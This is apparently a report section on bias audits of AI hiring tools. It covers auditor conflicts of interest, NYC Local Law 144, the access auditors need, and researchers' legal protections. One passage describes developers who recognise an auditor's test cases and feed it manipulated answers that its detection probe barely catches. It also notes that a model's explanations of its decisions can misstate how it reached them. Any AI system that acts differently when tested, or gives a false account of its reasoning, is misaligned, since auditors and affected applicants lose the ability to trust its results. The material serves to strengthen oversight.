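The source of the money matters too. The experiment did not test a fund that collects fees from the audited companies, because the researchers raised the money for its central fund themselves. Gujarat came closer to that arrangement in 2015, when it adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the factory pays a fixed price.

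Back-checks would be harder to use on bias audits. If two laboratories measure the same smoke and their answers differ by much, one of them has made a mistake. Two bias auditors with the same applicant records could compare different groups, get different answers and both be right. A back-check would catch an auditor who made up her figures, but it might miss one whose defensible choices all favoured her client.

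### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict, and their failure before the 2008 financial crisis is the usual example of its dangers. An agency grades how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's issuer pays for the grade. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared this to "one of the parties in court paying the judge's salary". In the 2000s, Wall Street banks bundled risky home loans into securities and needed high grades to sell them, partly because some pension funds could not buy anything rated below a certain level. Levin's Senate subcommittee had found that the three largest agencies doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion. Of the securities backed by subprime loans and given the top grade in 2006, 93% were later downgraded to junk.

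A bank could also shop for a grade. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, blamed the crisis largely on the payment system and on this practice, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. Issuers asked agencies for a preliminary view of a pool of loans. Shopping can inflate grades even if every agency is honest, because agencies sometimes disagree and the bank can hire the one that rates its loans highest. But some analysts did give in to commercial pressure, including one at Standard & Poor's who wrote of having to "massage" the figures for risky loans "to preserve market share".

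The same worry now appears in proposals for auditing the most advanced AI models, although these mostly concern safety and security rather than bias. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

The downgrades don't measure the effect of payment, because Levin also blamed mortgage fraud and statistical models built without enough data on the new kinds of loan. The 1970s allow a cleaner comparison, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 while Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's grades were higher until 1974. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers, its grades rose by an average of about a fifth of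 a rating category, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

But a higher grade is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors, so the old, lower grades may have been too harsh. Defenders of hired bias audits could make a similar argument, because a company that pays an auditor may also give the auditor records that no outsider would see.

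Changing who pays the auditor can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies for an agency with an important investor client. They gave higher ratings when the client would profit from a rise in the company's value, and lower ones when it would profit from a fall. The effect was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a slanted rating. A bias auditor paid by lawyers for rejected applicants would also have a conflict of interest, in the opposite direction from that of an auditor paid by the employer.

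### Pymetrics and HireVue

The two best-known paid audits of hiring software show that a company can pay for an audit without controlling what the public learns from it. In 2020 pymetrics agreed to pay Northeastern University $104,465 in three equal instalments, the last due within 30 days of the project's end. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and retrained any model that failed. The auditors set out to check that claim. They published their own report as well as an academic paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, with four authors from the university and four from the company.

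The critics who signed the open letter objected to the company's payment and to its employees' names on the paper. The auditors answer such doubts mainly by being open about their work. On *Algorithm Audits*, a page about that work, they say they "strive for as much transparency as possible" so that people can have confidence in the results. Openness helps because readers can see what the auditors tested and judge whether the test was a good one, but the audit still started from a claim the company had chosen to make.

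That starting point limited what the audit could find. A model can pass the four-fifths rule on the data its makers use before release and then fail it with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues later found such gaps among pymetrics's applicants. NextShark's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* reports that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the rate of the most-selected group for each position. The Northeastern audit probably missed such gaps because it examined how pymetrics built its models, not how applicants fared. An unpaid auditor with the same assignment could have missed them too.

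HireVue kept more control over ORCAA's audit by requiring readers to accept a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the final report. *Outsider Oversight* cites the case as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work by managing its publication. If the client misdescribes the findings, auditors and readers bound by confidentiality can't easily correct the error.

*Outsider Oversight* also includes HireVue among companies that critics accused of focusing on fairness to distract from harder questions, such as whether the product works. A program that scores video interviews could pass equal shares of men and women and still be no better than chance at identifying good employees. An auditor hired to look for bias could truthfully report finding none, and the client could then advertise that result to employers, who might take it as a recommendation of the product.

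### New York City's independent auditors

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer who uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must give impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a bad result only has to publish it.

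The city's rules require an independent auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement and to have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, she must not work for the employer or the software company or have a significant financial interest in either. These conditions exclude in-house auditors and shareholders, but they don't stop the employer from choosing and paying the auditor. The auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat also worked for firms separate from the companies they audited.

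Few employers have published audit results or notices to candidates. In September 2023 Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because each decides whether the law covers its software. Under the rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues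 call "null compliance". Some employers have also stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

This discretion weakens the law's protection against shopping for a good result. Suppose an employer commissions an audit and gets an impact ratio of 0.55. It could publish the figure, or its lawyers could decide that the software falls outside the law's definition because recruiters make the decisions. In that case, applicants would never see the audit report, even if the auditor was completely honest.

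Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved with the law for *Auditing Work*. According to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, the auditors among them said they had trouble getting the data they needed, even though clients had hired them. The auditors also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest employer or auditor could select the most flattering data. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools the law covers, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

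### How pooled data can hide a gap

The rules on data show how much discretion an honest auditor has. Suppose two employers use the same screening program, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.33 (men) |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

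The program selects far fewer women than men at A and far fewer men than women at B. When an auditor combines the results from A and B, the gaps cancel out completely.

The city's rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data from using the tool, or if it has never used the tool. Employer A can therefore hand over its 200 records and publish the pooled impact ratio of 1.00. But the rules don't require pooling, so an auditor who reported 0.60 for A alone would also comply. If A knows how each auditor works, it has a reason to hire the one who pools. A back-check of the arithmetic would reveal no error in either report.

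Pooling can also remove a small group from the results, because an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 20 of an employer's 200 applicants are Native Hawaiian, they make up 10% of its data. If the auditor adds 1,800 applicants from other employers, none of them Native Hawaiian, the group's share falls to 1% and the auditor can leave out its impact ratio.

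An auditor can have good reasons to pool employers' data. An employer with a dozen applicants can't learn much from its own impact ratio, and a software company may want to know how its product performs overall. Employers may also use the same underlying model. In the pymetrics data, 156 employers shared 42 models, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. An auditor who publishes the pooled ratio could still publish separate ratios for each employer with enough applicants. In HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana, one of the researchers who studied the pymetrics data, similarly advises employers to write contracts that require selection rates by position and demographic group.

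For tools that score applicants, the problem is the rule itself, which requires the auditor to report the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men and five are women. The impact ratio the auditor must report is 1.00, but the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. An auditor appointed and paid by the city would also have to publish the 1.00. She might be more willing to add the second figure, but if the rule required it, its publication wouldn't depend on her willingness.

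### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues made the fullest study of the results. They searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some of the software companies, and at least 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

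In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the individual ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8, but the two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of being low, at least one would be low 56% of the time. Hired auditors do sometimes report figures that their clients would probably prefer not to see, and some clients publish them, but nobody knows how many worse results employers have not published.

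The quality of the data is more worrying. The rules allow an auditor to use invented "test data" when there are too few real records for a meaningful analysis, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report's test data gave every group the same selection rate. A job applicant could not learn from either report how the software treats real people.

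Even when the records were real, readers often couldn't tell which employer they came from. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some underlying results. The law allows data to be pooled, which could explain the overlap, but someone applying to JetBlue would not know how much of its audit concerned JetBlue.

Most of the audits (83%) also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

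s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.90. If those 40 were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.21, if it selected them all.

On these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions are extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Either way, an auditor who reports 0.90 without a range overstates how certain the result is.

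One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. This doesn't prove the firm was lenient, since it may have failed some tools whose owners then kept quiet. But readers can't learn much from a pass when no failures are published.

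There is little sign that employers switched auditors to get a better result. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of those used the same auditor. However, an employer could have shopped around before the first audit, and a long relationship gives the auditor an income to protect. New York has no equivalent of Gujarat's three-year limit.

Gerchick and colleagues released their data, so another researcher could look for the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. An unusual number of impact ratios just above 0.80 would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that auditors had altered anything, because a software company that retrains its models until they pass, as pymetrics said it did, would produce the same cluster honestly. Duflo and colleagues could rule out the innocent explanation because they had back-checks. To do the same in New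 York, a researcher would need the applicants' records, which the law doesn't require employers to share.

### Who checks the auditors?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing its work from July 2023 to June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

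The department had also examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. This was a kind of back-check on the regulator rather than the auditors, and it tested compliance with the law, not whether the tools were biased. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

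The department's failure suggests that changing who pays the auditor would not be enough. The companies had neither chosen nor paid the department's staff, who still missed most of what another public body found in the same documents. The new auditors in Gujarat were independent of the factories, but they also had enough money to do the work and knew that someone might check it.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, agreeing to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, although it sells the audits that such enforcement would encourage. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost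 an employer more than $500,000. The penalty can deter employers only if they expect the city to impose it, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025.

DLA Piper, which advises employers, suggests they hire lawyers to do a "privileged" review of their existing audits. Privilege generally keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. Such a review could lead an employer to repair a bad audit or replace a biased tool, which would help future applicants. Confidentiality would also let the employer learn about a problem without telling the people it had already rejected.

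In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still citing the comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in the city's enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but a study doesn't change who appoints the auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies that build AI models also still choose and pay many of their evaluators. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

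## What access and legal protection do outside researchers need?

Outside auditors often lack the data or technical access they need, according to the 2022 survey of auditors. The access they need depends on what they want to find out. For many bias questions, records of what happened to real people matter more than the model's internal workings.

### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with "white-box" access, a full view of the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, documents and test results behind the system. For an audit of a hiring tool, the options look roughly like this:

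| Access | A bias question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Does the score change when only the name on a résumé changes? | How real applicants fare |
| Logs and outcome data | Did the employer reject more of the women who applied? | Why the tool scored them as it did |
| Training data | Did the tool learn from past decisions that favoured men? | Whether the finished tool repeats the pattern |
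| Model internals | Can the tool work out an applicant's sex from other details? | What recruiters do with the score |
| Documents and staff interviews | What did in-house tests find, and who decided to launch anyway? | Whether the account is accurate |

Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries alone because a system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't tell from queries alone which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to rank applicants by race, a filter may have blocked the question, and the model behind the filter might still rank them. When an auditor asks a language model to explain a decision, its explanation tends not to match how it reached the answer.

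To show what access to a model's internals adds, they give the example of a language model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can train a second program to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If its predictions are no better than chance, the model probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could run the same test for sex on a model that scores applicants. Accurate predictions would be less conclusive, because a model can encode an applicant's sex without using it in the score.

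A company's documents can help an auditor choose what to test. If they show that the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, she knows which social biases to look for first. With the company's own test results, she can look for problems its staff didn't test for. Companies publish little of this information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score fell to 41, from 58 a year earlier. Training data remained one of the weakest areas.

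*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Such access works the same way for any model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the company lets the auditor query the same system its customers use.

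### How much access does a fairness audit need?

Until recently this debate had few measurements. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of different sizes between two groups. They then trained a second program, which they call a probe, to estimate each gap from a set of queries and the classifier's responses. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the probe, and how much of the classifier's inner workings the probe could access.

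More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 means, for example, estimating a 20-point gap as 10 or 30 points.

A gap in selection rates is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the precision of an auditor's estimate depends largely on how many decisions she sees. If she sees 50 decisions for each group and the selection rates are around 40%, her margin of error on the gap is about 19 percentage points. With 5,000 decisions for each group, it is under 2 points. Looking inside the model does little to narrow that margin.

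Auditors can use these results to bargain. A company that won't reveal its model's internals might agree to more queries, and an auditor who wants to measure a gap would lose little by accepting. But the classifiers in this experiment had only five inputs and learned from invented data, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring tool. The auditor in the experiment also knew which group every case belonged to and received the classifier's genuine responses, advantages she may not have in practice.

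### When nobody recorded race or sex

The decision records that outside researchers obtain often omit applicants' race or sex. Applicants may not have stated this information, or the employer may keep it in a separate file. US law generally forbids lenders to ask for it, with exceptions that include mortgages. Without it, an auditor can calculate the overall selection rate but not impact ratios.

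Researchers can invent applicants and choose their names, as Wilson and Caliskan did, but this can't show how many real people a tool rejected. They can also ask volunteers to donate their records and state their own race and sex, although people who suspect unfair treatment may be more willing to volunteer.

Auditors can also estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, getting 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. The method assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

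Mistakes in these estimates can hide discrimination. Take a tool that selects 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white ones, an impact ratio of 0.60. If the auditor's method puts 30% of each group on the wrong list, and these mistakes have nothing to do with who was selected, the lists look like this:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
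| Auditor's "Black" list | 700 | 300 | 210 + 150 = 360 | 36% |
| Auditor's "white" list | 300 | 700 | 90 + 350 = 440 | 44% |

The impact ratio she calculates is 0.36 / 0.44 = 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin appears to pass it. More data won't correct this error, because the same share of people would still be on the wrong lists.

Mistakes in labelling race can also exaggerate a gap. If a tool favours applicants from wealthy areas, and the auditor's method labels Black residents of wealthy, mostly white areas as white, her "Black" list will leave out the Black applicants who did best. She can estimate the error if she knows the true race of even a small random sample, so a few hundred reliable records may be more useful to her than another million anonymous decisions.

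### When the company knows it is being tested

A company that recognises an auditor's account or test cases can give the auditor fairer results than its customers get. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know about a black-box test can change the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They can do this without intending fraud. For example, engineers who hear that an auditor will swap the names on résumés may fix the effect of names but never look at the effect of a women's college or a gap in employment.

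Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect deliberate cheating. In their second experiment, with 1,500 small classifiers, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a similar case, chosen to reverse the decision while keeping the classifier's apparent confidence about the same. They scored a probe on how well it told manipulated responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

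When the probe had access to only the final decisions, it scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score and all its internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. The probe was still a weak detector, and a determined developer could try to fake the internal signals too. An auditor can therefore measure a gap without seeing inside the model, but she may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether the company has given her genuine results.

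The auditor could also run 500 past applications from an employer's logs through the system the company has given her to test, and compare the results with the decisions the applicants received. If the system involves no randomness and 100 of the decisions differ, the company has given her a different version, updated the tool since, or changed the logs. An update is an innocent explanation, but the company should be able to say when it happened. Some applicants will have kept their rejection letters, so she can check part of the log without relying on the company.

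Logs also record what an employer did with the scores. A tool might rate men and women equally while recruiters overrule its ratings more often for women, and testing the tool alone would not reveal that difference.

Outside researchers can make it harder for a company to treat them differently from other users by not identifying themselves as researchers. Those who audited Facebook's ad delivery, for example, bought advertisements as any customer could. On other sites, a researcher may need to create fake accounts, which usually breaks the site's terms of service.

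### Anti-hacking law and the Ad Observatory

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms of service might violate it. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics who planned to test whether employment websites discriminated by race and sex sued the government in the US District Court for the District of Columbia before starting their tests. They intended to give the sites false information, and argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

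In March 2018 the court ruled that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did not cover most of the researchers' plans but did prohibit their fictitious accounts. Judge John Bates changed that reading in March 2020. He held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution under it. Other courts did not have to follow the ruling, which the ACLU of DC, on its page *Sandvig v. Barr*, called a victory for its clients but "just one judge's opinion".

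In June 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put something off limits without a technical barrier.

Neither ruling stops a company from suing. Bates found that terms of service could still create civil liability, as Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) reported. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article about her ideas for protecting outside auditors, Deborah Raji says that some companies have used civil suits to stop auditors from gathering data. A company can also close a researcher's account without going to court.

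In August 2021, Facebook disabled the personal accounts of the researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory and cut off their access to its data tools. The researchers, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why they saw them. Facebook had demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop. They were studying political advertising, but the method would suit a bias audit because it records what the platform shows to real people.

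Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Two days after the shutdown, the commission's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Facebook and rejected its use of the settlement, which did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not restore the accounts in response. Its privacy concern was worth discussing, since a badly written extension could copy private posts, but Facebook was also the subject of the research and made the decision alone.

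In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy may not cover bias audits, which look for unfair treatment rather than security flaws. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

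Copyright law creates a further risk because it forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress turned them down in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that companies' control over their own platforms, not the ban, caused the researchers' difficulties.

### Promises not to sue or suspend

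*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour in which companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. First, a company would promise not to sue them and would waive any terms of service that forbid their research. Second, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, to hear appeals, and to reinstate accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

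The proposal followed a review of seven companies' policies. Several already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection after seeing the results.

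"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case was already public. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its tool copied existing films and pictures. Much of the paper's other evidence comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, who had all gone ahead with such research. This evidence can't show how often companies suspend researchers, or how many people never started because they feared suspension.

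Some bias audits are riskier for researchers than others. A researcher who changes the names on a résumé and asks for a score is using a chatbot much as a recruiter would. A researcher who tests whether a model will insult some ethnic groups more readily than others has to ask for hate speech, which companies' usage policies forbid. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder problems to study for this reason.

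The 90-day delay also suits security flaws better than bias. Criminals could exploit a security flaw as soon as they read about it, so secrecy protects users while the company fixes it. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, secrecy mostly protects the company, and the women who apply during those 90 days would be better off knowing about the bias.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state on the most advanced models, also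 took up the idea.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to support a researcher if somebody else sues over authorised work. The safe harbour covers more than security, but adopting it is voluntary. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. In its policy, Anthropic told researchers not to publish a flaw without giving the company notice, but said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

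Scorecards can be misleading about the legal protection researchers have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes a "safe harbor" indicator that measures whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, so a developer could earn the point even if its stated policy is to sue them.

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies can make these promises now, without waiting for a law. But a company's promise binds only that company. If an employer builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model, OpenAI can't waive the employer's right to object to fictitious applicants. No company can waive criminal law either. A safe harbour also only lets researchers use access they already have, so it gives them no right to see logs or training data.

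### Article 40, step by step

The European Union's Digital Services Act does create such a right, for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A researcher who wants data that the public can't see goes through these steps under Article 40:

1. She must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit institute, and be independent of commercial interests. She has to disclose who funds the research, show that she can keep the data secure, explain why she needs it, and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
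2. Her project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the Union or judge what the platform does about them. The Act's list of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a bias audit can qualify.
3. She applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the platform is established. For many of the largest companies this is Ireland. She can also apply through the coordinator in her own country, who makes a first assessment.
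4. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether to approve her as a "vetted researcher" and, if so, sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the need, as Kalkar and colleagues note.
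6. The coordinator has 15 days to decide on the platform's request.

The platform therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that it dislikes the research question, and it doesn't choose the researcher. It can still raise objections about trade secrets, and it knows its databases far better than the coordinator does. A platform could offer totals by country instead of individual records, and the coordinator would need some expertise to see that those totals can't reveal an intersectional gap.

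Article 40 has a second route, for data that anyone can already see on the platform. Researchers at non-profit bodies outside universities may use it, and they apply to the platform without needing a coordinator's approval. This is quicker in principle, but the company, not the coordinator, makes the first decision.

The second route has produced the main enforcement so far. In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, which often left them with partial or unreliable results. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from scraping public data. That case took two years, which is most of the length of a three-year research grant.

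The route for private data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying with the Act. The fine against X gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show how coordinators handle disputes over trade secrets.

### AI systems that Article 40 doesn't cover

Article 40 could help a researcher study how LinkedIn or Facebook distributes job advertisements, because both are very large platforms. It would not help her study a screening tool that a software company sells to employers, even if the tool scores millions of applicants, because applicants aren't users of a platform.

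The Union's AI Act regulates such tools as "high-risk" but, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out, gives researchers and civil society no access to data. The paper argues for an amendment that would let them see the data and models of high-risk systems. It also calls for journalists and campaign groups to get fuller access under the Digital Services Act.

A voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models provides for deeper access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must normally give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal signals. But this access is for assessing systemic risks, which in the code mainly means catastrophic ones, and a company can skip the outside evaluation if reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail.

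Even a public auditor with legal powers can have trouble getting data when the organisation that uses a system didn't build it. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's Auditor General credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. A right of access to the employer's or agency's records would not have been enough, so Kalkar and colleagues want developers to be required to share what they hold too.

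### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Application records contain people's addresses, work histories and sometimes disabilities, and a leaked model could help competitors or criminals. Even black-box access carries some risk, because Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract a model's training data or copy its abilities.

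The objection to revealing model internals is probably the strongest of these, but it matters least for fairness audits. Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals helped little in measuring a gap, while more data helped a lot. A company can therefore keep its internals, its most valuable secret, private and still let an outsider measure its impact ratios. It has a weaker case for withholding decisions and group totals, which show how the tool treats people but not how to build it.

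When an auditor needs more access, perhaps to rule out a manipulated test, Casper and colleagues describe several ways to control it. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let her run approved analyses remotely. It can give her a mock model and mock data to write her tests on, and run the finished tests on the real ones. Or she can work in a secure room at its offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which financial auditors already follow, would cover what she remembers afterwards.

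Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, even with these methods, some apparently harmless outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Somebody therefore has to settle disputes over individual requests, and if the company does so, it controls the audit again.

Privacy protection can also distort results most for small groups. Data holders sometimes add a small random number to each count to keep individuals from being identified. If a tool selected 6 of 20 Native Hawaiian applicants and the holder adds or subtracts up to 3, the published selection rate could be anything from 15% to 45%. For a group with 600 selected out of 2,000, the same change moves the rate by at most 0.15 percentage points. An auditor studying a small group may have to see the exact records in a secure room and publish only her conclusion.

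Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report of an evaluation to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. They also want evaluators to report what they could not assess because a company withheld information. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the records that would reveal it.

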